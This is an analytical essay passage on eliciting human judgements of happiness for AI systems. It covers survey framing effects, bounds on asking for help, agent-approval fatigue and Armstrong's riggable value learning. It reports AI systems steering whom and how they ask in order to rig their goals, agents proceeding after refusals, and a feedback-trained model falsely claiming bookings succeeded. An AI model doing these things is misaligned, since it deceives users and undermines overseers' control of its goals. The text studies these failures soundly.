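The same rule can lead people to separate two readings that they normally treat as almost the same. In a smaller experiment, 40 students in Mannheim rated their happiness and satisfaction with life. The correlation was 0.91 when the questions simply appeared in the questionnaire, and 0.59 when an introduction presented them as two aspects of well-being. A system that told people it was trying to distinguish pleasure from satisfaction might make them exaggerate the difference.

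Question order does sometimes change the average answer. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found that 52.4% of married Americans called themselves very happy when the general question came first, but only 38.1% did so after a question about their marriage. Most of them were very happily married, so those asked about their marriage first may then have judged only the rest of their lives. In another survey, people reported greater general happiness after a question about marriage than after one about money.

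Schwarz and Strack (1999), in *Reports of Subjective Well-Being*, concluded from results like these that reports of well-being do not reflect a stable inner state, and that people form them on the spot from whatever comes to mind. Later evidence suggests this goes too far. In 2005, Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi pooled the experiments on question order and found a much smaller average effect than the dating study had. Schimmack has since written on his blog, Replication Index, that the strong effects come from a few of Schwarz and Strack's own studies.

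Schimmack is a party to the dispute, but other researchers have found much the same. *The Short-Term Stability of Life Satisfaction Judgments* compared people's answers within a single interview and found that the questions in between had only small effects. The Eurobarometer, a large European survey, used to ask about life satisfaction after a series of opinion questions, but moved the question to the front in 2002. *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* reports no noticeable change in the answers. *What do Subjective Well-Being Judgments Mean?* points out that people's judgements of their lives stay fairly stable over time, which would be strange if they depended mainly on the previous question.

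*The Financial Crisis and the Well-Being of Americans* (2012), by the economist Angus Deaton, reports one large exception in Gallup's daily survey of about 1,000 Americans. For a time, Gallup asked a random half of its respondents political questions before asking them to rate their lives, and that half gave clearly lower ratings. Deaton estimated that three-quarters of the population would have had to lose their jobs to lower the average rating as much. The effect mostly disappeared after Gallup dropped one of the political questions and added a question about people's personal lives as a buffer.

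Order effects therefore seem to be usually small but occasionally huge, and the huge ones are hard to predict. They may also vary by culture. In *Life Satisfaction Judgments and Item-Order Effects Across Cultures*, Saeki, Oishi and colleagues found that Americans gave more weight to the best parts of their lives than Japanese participants did, particularly after answering questions about each part. The studies that found small effects are also a limited guide to unprecedented lives, because they asked people about their own lives, which people know well. The neighbours don't have that knowledge of a life without memory, so an earlier question may influence them more.

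Judging a long series of cases can shift the concept people are applying. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), David Levari and colleagues showed people hundreds of dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare, people started to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. They did this even when the researchers warned them about the change or offered them money to stay consistent. Participants who judged whether faces were threatening, or whether research proposals were unethical, also widened their concepts when such cases became rare.

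Suppose the care home improves and real misery becomes rare. If the neighbours judge residents as they judged dots, they will start calling mildly bored people unhappy. The system's data would then have different labels for identical afternoons in January and June. This might be an error, but it might also be a reasonable rise in standards. A nurse with no emergencies is right to attend to smaller complaints, but should still not record them as emergencies.

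### Which answers are on offer

Rowland gave people two boxes to tick, one for the machine and one for reality. A convinced hedonist would want a third box for "no preference", since hedonism holds that two equally enjoyable lives are equally good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this omission serious enough to undermine the study. Rowland can reply that participants also had to explain their choices. Of the 73 who chose reality, only one said the choice made no difference, and most said that reality mattered in itself. Indifferent participants should also have split about evenly between the boxes.

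The explanations help make the study more credible, but it has another problem. When the two lives are equally enjoyable, Boris gives up nothing by choosing reality, so even someone who was 99% sure that only pleasure matters would still choose it, just in case. The 90% result shows that few people are certain that reality is worthless, but it gives little idea of how much pleasure they would give up for it. A system needs that information to decide between the actor and the volunteers, so it would have to ask about lives in which choosing reality means having less pleasure.

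The numbers on a scale can also change how people interpret a question. In 1991, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked German adults how successful they had been in life. On a scale from 0 to 10, 34% chose a number from 0 to 5. On a scale from −5 to +5 with the same labels at the ends, only 13% chose a number from −5 to 0. People apparently took 0 on the first scale to mean an absence of success and −5 on the second to mean failure. The survey of locked-in patients used a scale from −5 to +5, but it defined both ends by the patient's own past, which may have reduced this effect.

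### Repairing the question

Some of these effects are easy to reduce. A survey can place a neutral question between two topics, as Gallup did, or put its questions in random order. *Rationale, conceptual issues, and resultant protocol*, the plan for a study of how people value health gains for children and adults, uses random order. Its designers worried that people who had just considered children with short lives would still be thinking about length of life when the next question was about quality. They also put questions about general opinions last. Random order doesn't remove the effect from any one person's answers, but it stops the effect from pushing everyone the same way.

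Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a reversal test for status quo bias. Suppose the actor visits Beth twice a week, and the neighbours oppose both more visits and fewer. It would be a coincidence if the home had picked the ideal number, so the neighbours should be able to say why two is right. If they can't, status quo bias is a likely explanation. EA Forum's *Reversal test* distinguishes this from a related check, in which people imagine that a proposed change is already in place. De Brigard's question about the machine is an example of the second check. Smith's objection shows that failing either check is only a reason for suspicion, because people can have good reasons to keep what they have.

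Giving people more time to think may not help much. Philosophers who have thought about the experience machine for years are hardly more consistent about it than anyone else, and warning people didn't stop them from calling more dots blue. Time probably helps most when people use it to learn facts they lacked. The system could let the neighbours question it about the woman with amnesia before they answer, and note what they ask. If several ask whether her condition ever distresses her, the first description should have included that information.

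Balanced descriptions have a similar difficulty, because someone has to decide what counts as balanced. A system could have one person describe the actor's visits as favourably as possible and another describe them as unfavourably as possible, and show the neighbours both. This protects against omissions that either person would notice, but in ancient Greece it would not have protected against leaving out a fact that nobody yet knew was important.

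The system could also average the results from several wordings, but the average depends on which wordings it includes. If it averaged Nozick's question with the two versions of Boris, it would find that 73% of people prefer reality. If it replaced the equally happy Boris with De Brigard's prisoner, the figure would fall to 47%, even though the people and their values could be the same. Comparing the results is more useful than averaging them, because a large difference means that the system should not yet rely on any of the answers.

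The system could then show a neighbour both questions about the actor, point out that she opposed both hiring him and sending him away, and ask whether she thinks the two cases differ. If she says that Beth's attachment matters, her answers were consistent all along, and the system has learned about a feature to include in future questions. She might instead say that she hadn't noticed the conflict and would now like to change one of her answers. Unlike averaging the answers, this method lets people judge which differences are relevant. However, people like to appear consistent, and some will invent a reason on the spot. The system could test a stated reason on a new case, such as a resident who has met her "grandson" only once.

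Some disagreement will remain after these steps. A neighbour may agree that the two descriptions are of the same case, see that her answers conflict, and still feel drawn to each answer when she reads its question. The system would then have no good reason to treat either wording as the true one. It should record that her view depends on the description, and look for an action that she accepts under both. In Beth's case, one such action is for the home to let the actor she knows keep visiting but hire no others. For a new kind of life, the corresponding policy would be to create none but protect any that already exist. That policy is cautious only if the system asks before it makes the first one.

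## How the number of questions grows

A system can word every question fairly and still ask too many. Soares imagines one that learns what people value from labelled examples and asks its programmers about whatever the examples leave open. It asks about wind patterns in the first week and differences in elevation in the second, although the programmers find it obvious that brains matter more to happiness than elevation does. By the time it asks whether brains are necessary, they have long since lost interest.

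Ordering its questions better would help this system. If it asked only about differences that affected its decisions, it would skip most of the questions about wind. It would still have to get through the remaining questions, and their number would probably grow as the system became more capable, for two reasons.

### Finer distinctions and new situations

A more capable system can distinguish cases that used to look the same to it. Suppose the neighbours in the care home once told the system that residents who enjoy their lunch are having a good day. If the system later learns to tell enjoyment of the food from relief that yesterday's nausea has passed, it has to find out whether the old answer covered both. Each such distinction can split a group of cases that a single answer used to settle.

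The system's own plans also create situations that nobody has had to judge before. No one in the home needed to decide whether an actor should be paid to play Beth's grandson until the system thought of hiring one. Once he starts visiting, the neighbours have to decide whether he may accept birthday money from her, and what should happen if she leaves him her house. A system that acts, rather than only watching people, can produce new situations much faster than the world otherwise would. The more it can do, the further its plans can depart from the labelled data.

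Meanwhile the home has the same number of neighbours, with the same number of free afternoons.

### Counting the questions

Suppose a resident's life can have ten features, such as pleasure, memory and real friends, each either present or absent. There are 2^10, or 1,024, possible combinations. The number of questions the system needs depends on how the features work together.

In the easy case, each of the ten features is either required for happiness or irrelevant to it, so there are 1,024 possible readings. Ten error-free yes/no answers are enough to identify the right one. The system can describe a life that lacks only memory, ask whether that life is happy, and then do the same for the other nine features. Each answer halves the number of remaining readings, so an eleventh feature would add one question.

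In the hard case, people could judge any combination happy or unhappy, regardless of how they judge the others. The system would need all 1,024 answers, and an eleventh feature would raise the number to 2,048. Happiness probably falls between the easy and hard cases. The neighbours might object to the false grandson only if Beth doesn't know that he is an actor, so the system has to ask about his visits and her knowledge together. Ten features form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and any of these might need its own question.

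People also give imperfect answers. If each answer is right 70% of the time, the information it carries, in bits, is:

1 + 0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.12

Picking one reading out of 1,024 takes ten bits, so the system needs at least roughly 84 answers instead of ten, even with cleverly chosen questions. If it asked each of the ten questions nine times, for a total of 90, and took the majority answer to each, each majority would be right about 90% of the time, but all ten would be right only about 35% of the time.

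The figure of 84 assumes that the readings start out equally likely and that mistakes are independent. A framing effect breaks the second assumption, because nine people asked the same slanted question can all make the same mistake. Most importantly, the calculation assumes that a right answer exists. Frank could extend "happiness" either way, so he has no right answer to give. If the system collected 84 answers from him anyway, the calculation would still pick out the reading that fit them best.

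### Learning when to reply "I don't know"

The count of ten also assumes that the system can choose its questions. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) studies a learner that must take cases as they come. For each case, it must either answer correctly or say "I don't know", in which case it is then told the correct answer. The aim is to find a limit on how many times it will have to say "I don't know".

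If the answers are reliable and a finite list of hypotheses includes the correct one, the learner can use the strict rule described earlier of answering only when all the remaining hypotheses agree. Otherwise it replies "I don't know", learns the correct answer and crosses out every hypothesis that got the case wrong.

Each "I don't know" removes at least one hypothesis, so a learner that starts with N hypotheses can give this reply at most N − 1 times. With 1,024 hypotheses, the limit is 1,023. The learner might give it far less often, but an unlucky series of cases could eliminate the hypotheses one at a time.

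Knowing what kind of rule to look for can greatly reduce the limit. In the paper's example, a bar has one regular who starts fights and another whose presence prevents them. With ten regulars, any of 1,024 groups might turn up on a given night. A learner that memorised the result for each group might have to answer "I don't know" on 1,024 nights. A learner told that there is one troublemaker and one peacemaker would have only 90 possible pairs to consider, so it would answer "I don't know" on at most 89 nights.

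A rule that requires several features at once is hard for this kind of learner, which isn't allowed to make mistakes. With n features, the number of "I don't know" replies can grow like 2^(n/2), which is about 1,000 for 20 features and a million for 40. A learner that may make mistakes can instead guess "no" whenever it is unsure, and it then makes at most n + 1 mistakes, or 41 for 40 features.

Whether 41 mistakes are acceptable depends on what they are. In the care home, guessing "no" about the woman with amnesia means taking the pianist away from her. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) analyses learners between the two extremes, which are allowed to make some mistakes and leave some cases unanswered. A designer could let such a learner guess when the home could put a mistake right the next day, and require it to ask in all other cases.

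Disagreement among people raises the number of questions again. Suppose the system has to estimate what share of the public would call the woman happy, to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence. A formula that Li, Littman and Walsh give for estimating an unknown probability requires 185 answers about this one case.

### A guarantee that questions become rarer

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, from a medical error to an attack on a power grid. Their system can ask a mentor, who shows it what to do in the current situation. They want the system to be almost as safe as the mentor and to ask less and less often.

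They first prove that no system can do this in general. In the proof, all possible situations lie along a line divided into many short sections. Each section has one safe action and one slightly risky one, and knowing which is which in one section reveals nothing about the next. A system that asks less and less often will enter most sections without having asked about them and have to guess, and some fixed share of its guesses will be wrong. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but over a long enough period the total makes catastrophe almost certain, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

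The positive result therefore assumes that the system could learn the mentor's way of acting in an ordinary setting where mistakes do little harm, and that an action the mentor took in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The mentor also has to be fairly safe, because the guarantee only compares the system with the mentor. If the mentor would make a million semi-sentient teddy bears, a system that did the same would still meet the guarantee.

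Under these assumptions, the system uses a standard learning method to propose an action, then looks for a similar past situation in which the mentor took that action. If it finds one, it takes the proposed action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. It also sometimes asks at random to give the learning method more answers. Plaut and colleagues prove that as the period of operation gets longer, the extra risk of catastrophe and the share of situations in which the system asks both approach zero.

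The share of steps on which the system asks for help can approach zero very slowly. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the result to systems that must do a job well in addition to avoiding disaster. If n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation and T is the number of steps, the number of questions grows no faster than T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), apart from some factors that don't depend on T. The share therefore falls at least as fast as T^(−1/(2n+2)), apart from the same factors.

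| Dimensions that describe a situation | How many times longer the system must run for the guaranteed asking rate to halve |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 64 |
| 5 | 4,096 |
| 10 | about 4.2 million |

If the guarantee for ten dimensions allowed questions in 10% of situations over one year, it would take about four million years to bring that figure down to 5%. These are worst-case limits, and a real system might do far better. But they show how much longer finer distinctions can take, since each extra dimension multiplies the time by four. The limit also contains a term for the range of situations the system meets, raised to the power of n, the number of dimensions. If the system's own plans doubled that range, the term would grow 1,024-fold for ten dimensions.

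Many of these questions are needed because the learner starts with no knowledge, so the mentor's answers have to cover the whole space of situations. Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial set of data could significantly improve the limits. A language model already has such data about ordinary life, so it would hardly need to ask about wind. It has much less data about a life without memory, and none about a kind of life that doesn't exist yet.

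The proof also needs a perfect measure of similarity. The 2025 paper gives the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm across, which normally carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the measure would have to rate the two spots as very different. A system that rated the woman with amnesia as similar to the other contented residents would find plenty of similar cases and never ask about her.

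Simpler tests haven't come close to a perfect measure. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut reports that further experiments on asking for help in CoinRun had moderate success at best. One of the two best methods ignored what was on the screen and gave the program a fixed chance of asking at every step. This worked because a program that had missed the coin stayed in the level longer, and so was more likely to ask eventually. It also depended on the wrong goal, running to the wall, being harmless in CoinRun, so the program could safely ask late.

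### Rarer questions and more of them

Armstrong is more optimistic. In 2026 he predicted that each answer would teach a system more about its user's values, so questions would become rarer and the user would hand over more of the work. He doesn't prove this or estimate how quickly it would happen. But he reasonably argues that the commercial assistants he has in mind mostly need the norms of their role, such as not deceiving anyone and obeying the law, and that people agree about these far more than about moral theory.

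That seems plausible for an assistant that pays invoices. It helps less with a system whose job is to make people happy, because no norm about treating people decently settles whether contentment they have forgotten counts toward their happiness.

The total number of questions can also rise while the number per task falls. Suppose an assistant asks ten questions in its first 100 tasks. A year later it asks only two per 100, but its user is pleased with it and has given it 1,000 tasks, so she now gets 20 questions. The rate may not fall that far if she also gives it stranger tasks than before, as people do with an assistant they trust.

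Plaut acknowledges that asking may become unworkable once there are too many agents for each supervisor. He argues that developers shouldn't deploy agents in high-stakes areas unless people can supervise them at least partly, but concedes that commercial pressure may lead developers to do it anyway.

### How often agents ask and how people reply

The best evidence so far comes from coding agents, which are programs that write software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 500,000 sessions with its agent, Claude Code. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and less often to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%).

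The same study partly supports Armstrong. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The drop doesn't show that answers made later questions unnecessary, since the models also improved over those months. Claude also did the classifying, and Anthropic warns that some of Claude's questions may have been needless or badly timed.

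As people gained experience with Claude Code, they became less likely to approve its actions one at a time. New users let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic takes this to mean that they had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is a sensible way to supervise work that can be undone, but it is less useful for a decision to create a new kind of mind, because the supervisor would notice the decision only after it had been made.

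People who do answer each request rarely refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone is weak evidence of a problem. In a more worrying experiment from the same article, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one request had been replaced with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

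Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most such requests with an automated check. The testers also had little to lose, because they weren't working on their own projects. But other work supports the same conclusion. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents tried to do more than their task required. Participants approved 40% to 67% of the requests for such actions that reached them, depending on their group.

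One of those groups had written standing rules in advance, which is an obvious way to reduce the number of questions. In the first 94 people analysed, this group blocked 25 percentage points less of the overreach than people who reviewed requests themselves without such rules. Only 16 people had written rules at that stage, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, a rule can't mention something its author hadn't heard of when writing it.

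*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had switched off approval because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests per session. In another 31, the requests showed a command but not what it would do. The care home could make the same mistake by asking a neighbour to approve "schedule change 14" without saying that it would take the pianist away from the woman with amnesia.

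Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, quotes one who refused several requests and then watched the agent continue another way. The study also warns that repeated approval may come from habit, tiredness or the need to get on with the work, rather than from growing trust. A system that treated every approval as labelled data would mistake these for preferences.

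Fatigue also increases the number of questions needed. Suppose that half of the system's questions should be answered "no", and that the neighbours never refuse wrongly. If they refuse 17% of the proposals they ought to refuse, as the testers did early on, each answer provides about 0.09 bits of information, and the system needs about 110 questions to get ten bits. If they refuse only 5%, as the testers did later, each answer provides about 0.025 bits, and the system needs about 390 questions. The extra questions tire people further, so a system that responds to poor answers by asking more can end up getting less information from each one.

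People may pay more attention to questions about happiness than to requests to run a command. Anthropic's figures offer slight evidence of this. Users rejected 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of single requests. A plan sets out what the agent intends and why, and it comes up less often. The care home would probably get better answers by bringing the neighbours one proposal about paid companions each month than by asking about every visit. But a single "yes" would then cover many cases, including some that the neighbours never pictured.

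### Predicting the answers instead

A system could avoid tiring people with questions by predicting their answers. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which answered questions as each person. On the General Social Survey, which measures American attitudes, the simulations matched people's answers about 69% of the time. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time, so the simulations were about 85% as accurate as the people themselves.

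This result is impressive for familiar questions, but a later, broader test was less encouraging. Tianyi Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A mega-study of digital twins*, built simulated versions of people from their answers to hundreds of earlier questions, then compared these "twins" with the real people in 19 new studies. The average correlation between a twin's answers and the real person's was only about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The detailed personal data helped predict how people differed from one another, but did little to improve predictions of their exact answers.

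Both teams used models that are now old, and current ones may predict people considerably better. But people who, like Edith, form an opinion while answering are a problem for any model. A model might correctly predict that she would count contentment without memory as happiness 60% of the time, but the prediction would not show what she would decide after a week of thought. Even a correct prediction would not count as her decision under the OpenAI principle described earlier.

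A simulated answer also adds no new facts about people, because it draws on what the model already contains. If nobody in the model's data ever considered memory, a thousand simulated neighbours will probably all overlook it, even though a real neighbour might mention it unprompted.

A system could use predictions to decide which questions to leave out. It might simulate a thousand people, find that nearly all of them care about brains and hardly any care about wind, and stop asking about wind. It could then ask real people only about the cases that divided the simulated ones. However, the twins in the 2025 study varied less in their answers than the real people did. A case that divides real people evenly could therefore look nearly unanimous in simulation, and the system would wrongly leave it out.

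Designers could check for this by having the system put a random sample of the skipped questions, say one in 20, to real people. If their answers kept matching the predictions, the system could go on skipping similar questions. The sample would have to include unfamiliar cases, because accurate predictions about lunches and visitors are weak evidence that the system can predict people's views on a new kind of mind.

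## How a system could steer people toward the easier reading

A system that can predict people's answers well enough to skip some questions can also use its predictions to get the answers that benefit it. Some readings of happiness are much easier to satisfy than others. If the system's score depends on which reading people endorse, it benefits when they endorse an easier one, and it also chooses what to ask them.

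A system can steer people toward the easier reading even if nobody builds it to manipulate them. Armstrong showed in a blog post, *Cake, or death!*, that this can follow from ordinary calculations of expected scores. He set out the same calculations more formally in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015).

### Cake or death

The example takes its name from a comedy sketch by Eddie Izzard. An agent is unsure which of two goals is correct and gives each a probability of 0.5. Under one goal it scores a point for every cake it bakes, and under the other a point for every death it causes. It can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. Before acting, it can ask its programmer which goal is correct. Asking carries no penalty, and the answer would remove all its uncertainty.

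If the agent doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, because it values them at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 points and a cake at 0.5.

A naive agent uses its present uncertainty to judge what it would do after asking. It knows it would bake a cake if the programmer said "cake", but it still values that cake at 0.5. It likewise values the three deaths that would follow the answer "death" at 1.5. The two answers are equally likely, so asking is worth:

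0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1

This is less than 1.5, so the naive agent doesn't ask. Its mistake is to judge its future actions by values it will no longer have. A corrected agent recognises that if the programmer says "cake", cake is the correct goal and the cake is worth a full point. If the programmer says "death", the three deaths are worth 3. Asking is now worth:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

The corrected agent therefore asks. But suppose it works out beforehand that the programmer will say "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it stays uncertain and can still count three deaths as 1.5, so it keeps quiet and causes the deaths.

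| Agent | Expected score if it asks | Expected score if it doesn't | Does it ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1 | 1.5 | no |
| Corrected, can't predict the answer | 2 | 1.5 | yes |
| Corrected, expects "cake" | 1 | 1.5 | no |
| Corrected, expects "death" | 3 | 1.5 | yes |

The last row follows from the same sums. Armstrong points out that an agent that expects the easy answer has a strong incentive to ask, and will give up some of its score to make sure somebody confirms that answer.

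The agent in the blog post changes its probabilities only when it hears the programmer's answer, so it can stay uncertain by not asking, even if it knows the programmer will say "cake". A reader of the post objected that this knowledge is already enough evidence that cake is correct, which would be true of a well-designed agent. The OpenAI principle described earlier, that a model should not treat its prediction of people's decision as a decision they have made, could leave a similar gap. It protects people only if the system must also wait for their decision before acting.

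Armstrong wants the agent's beliefs about its goal to obey a rule that already applies to ordinary evidence. A patient can find out from a test whether she is ill, but she can't make the illness less likely by avoiding the test. For any goal u and any action a, the rule is:

E[P(u is correct | a)] = P(u is correct)

Here P is a probability and E is the average over all possible outcomes. The programmer's answer can move the probability of "cake" from 0.5 to 0 or 1, but the agent's decision to ask must not change it on average.

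Even this rule leaves a loophole. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, but won't find out which is easier until just before it acts. It expects 1.5 points, because it will make three of the easier thing, which has a 50% chance of being the correct goal. A reliable adviser is about to tell it that the correct goal is whichever is harder. Listening would lower its expected score to 1 point, so it has a reason to avoid the adviser. Doing so doesn't break the rule, because the probability of each goal is 0.5 whether it listens or not. Armstrong closes the loophole by requiring the rule to hold given any fact the agent might learn, such as which thing is easier to make.

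### A child who chooses which parent to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives general definitions of this problem. In its example, a child can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor, so it asks one parent and treats the answer as final. The child would score 10 on the banker's goal, which is easier to satisfy, but only 1 on the doctor's. Whether the child can exploit this difference depends on what it knows about its parents.

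| What the child knows | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | The learning process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its parents agree, but it doesn't know on which career | 50% | 50% | uninfluenceable |
| Each parent might say either, independently of the other | 50% | 50% | unriggable, but not uninfluenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | riggable |

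A learning process is riggable if its expected outcome depends on what the learner does, and unriggable if it doesn't. A child's process of learning its goal from its parents is riggable if the child knows how they disagree, because it can choose its own goal by choosing which parent to ask. A process is uninfluenceable if its outcome depends only on facts outside the learner's control. For example, if the parents always agree, the child can only find out what they think.

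In the middle row, the child can't make "banker" more likely, because either parent has an even chance of saying it. But if the parents disagree, the child's choice still determines which career it pursues.

A chess example shows how much harm this can do. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent scores a point if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the goal so that it scores if the other side wins. Either way, the goal has a 50% chance of being "white wins", so the process is unriggable. The agent will still reverse the goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

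Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse: any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected goals, as long as the model includes enough possible worlds. But the counterpart leads to the same behaviour, so switching to it wouldn't stop the chess agent from losing on purpose.

### The same choice in the care home

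We can replace the two careers with happiness, taking felt pleasure as the easy reading and a life that is going well as the hard one. Suppose the care home's plan for next month would score 10 for felt pleasure, because good food and music are easy to provide, but only 1 for how well the residents' lives are going, because broken families are hard to mend. Of two neighbours, Nora thinks happiness is pleasure and Oscar thinks it is a life going well. The system has information about both their views and will treat whichever answer it gets as final.

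If it asks Nora it scores 10, and if it asks Oscar it scores 1. The residents' month is the same in both cases.

The system can do something worse than overrate its own performance. Suppose Nora has moved to the coast, and sending a carer to interview her means cancelling an outing, so the residents lose one point on each reading.

| | Score for felt pleasure | Score for a life going well | Reading that the answer selects | Score the system counts |
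|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask Nora | 9 | 0 | felt pleasure | 9 |
| Ask Oscar | 10 | 1 | a life going well | 1 |

Asking Oscar is better for the residents whichever reading is correct. The system sends the carer to Nora anyway, because it compares a score of 9 on her reading with a score of 1 on his. A rigging agent can thus choose an option that is worse on every reading in order to be scored on a more generous scale.

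The figures follow the paper's example, in which asking the mother carries a penalty of 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice. They also prove that any riggable process would lead to one if its designers suitably reassigned the goals among the possible answers. A riggable system may therefore behave well only because its present goals happen not to reward the sacrifice.

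### A robot between two parents

The same paper tests the idea on a simulated robot in a grid of twelve squares. Money lies one step north of the robot and a stethoscope one step south. Its father is one step west and its mother two steps east. The money is worth 10 on the banker's goal, the stethoscope is worth 1 on the doctor's, and each step subtracts 0.1 on both goals. A robot that asks nobody gives each goal a weight of one half.

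The researchers used the mother's opinion as the standard for the right answer. They compared the robot with another whose goal depended on what she would say if asked, a remedy discussed in the next section.

| What the parents would say | What the robot learned to do | Score by its own count | Score on the correct goal | Score available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
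| Both "doctor" | ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each, all combinations equally likely | ask the father, then act on his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

When the mother would say "banker", the robot already knows her answer and could take the money in one step, scoring 9.9. But the banker's goal only counts fully once the robot has heard her say it, so the robot takes five steps to walk to her and back. The detour lowers the score on both goals by 0.4. In the care home, the system would keep asking Nora questions whose answers it already knew, to get her approval on record, and this would look like conscientious consultation.

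When both parents would say "doctor", the robot avoids asking them. Until it asks, it can count the money at half its value, which gives 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Under the correct goal the money is worth nothing, so the robot's true score is −0.1. It could have scored 0.9 by picking up the stethoscope.

In the last case the robot asks its father because he is closer, not to push toward the money, and it finishes in three steps instead of five. This is harmless when the parents agree, but half the time they don't, and the robot then picks up the wrong object and scores −0.3. Its average score is 0.25 × 9.7 + 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.5 × (−0.3) = 2.45. A care home system might ask whichever neighbours answer the phone fastest. An inspector looking for a drift toward the easier reading would find none, even though the system would still be choosing its goal by convenience.

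These experiments show that the incentive exists, but not how common it is. The scores follow from the rules by arithmetic, and training the robot by trial and error only confirms that a simple learner can find the best plan. When the robot knew that its parents agreed on a career but didn't know which one, it learned the same plan as the comparison robot.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This conclusion is more worrying for the proposal to ask people, because a system that stops to ask what happiness means, adds the answer to its data and carries on is such a process.

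### Ways to get the preferred answer

The child can only choose between two parents. A system that talks to people has many more options, most of which Armstrong listed in 2015:

- It can choose whom to ask. If retired neighbours have tended to favour pleasure, it can put its next question to retired neighbours.
- It can choose when to ask. People answer differently when they are tired and when they are alert, and a system that knows their routines can wait for the right moment.
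- It can choose the words. Besides asking leading questions, it can use a term in a sense that it knows the other person doesn't share.
- It can decide not to ask at all, like the agent that expects to hear "cake".
- It can change the person first, with a bribe, a threat or gentler means. In the most extreme case it takes over the channel and writes the answers itself.

Examples are particularly useful for steering people. Many people would pull a lever to divert a runaway train so that it kills one person instead of several, but would refuse to push someone in front of the train for the same purpose. A system that generalises from people's verdicts could show them only the case whose verdict supports the easier reading.

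Armstrong later described a similar problem in his work on happiness. If a system can choose between two questions, can predict the answers to both, and those answers imply very different goals, it is close to choosing its own goal and having people approve it. In the care home, it could ask the neighbours, "She loved her lunch today. Isn't that worth something?" Or it could ask, "Would you call your own life happy if you forgot every day of it by evening?" Most people might well say yes to the first and no to the second. The system could record either reply as the neighbours' view of contentment without memory.

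Neither question contains a lie, and an honest survey designer might have written either. But a system that chooses its wording by the expected score will push answers the same way every time, while unintended framing effects can push them in any direction.

Asking people can also be hard to distinguish from changing them. Armstrong and colleagues mention an algorithm that gets its reward indirectly when a user enters a secret password. It has a reason to give the user the password while pretending to ask for it. Hibbard conceded that his 2001 design would similarly have modified people to make them easier to satisfy. In an extreme case, a more elaborate version of cake or death, the world contains a hundred people who would say "cake" and one who would say "death", and the agent is responsible for raising the next thousand. It chooses how many of each kind to raise before it asks its question.

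### Models trained to please simulated users

Experiments with language models give some evidence of whether real training produces this behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. The model had ordinary safety training and at first behaved almost entirely well, but it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds.

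In one setting, the user asked the model to book a ticket, and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to cast doubt on the trip, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather, and to keep asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong. The last two tactics resemble steered clarifying questions. They look like attempts to find out what the user wants, but training favoured them because they avoided a bad rating.

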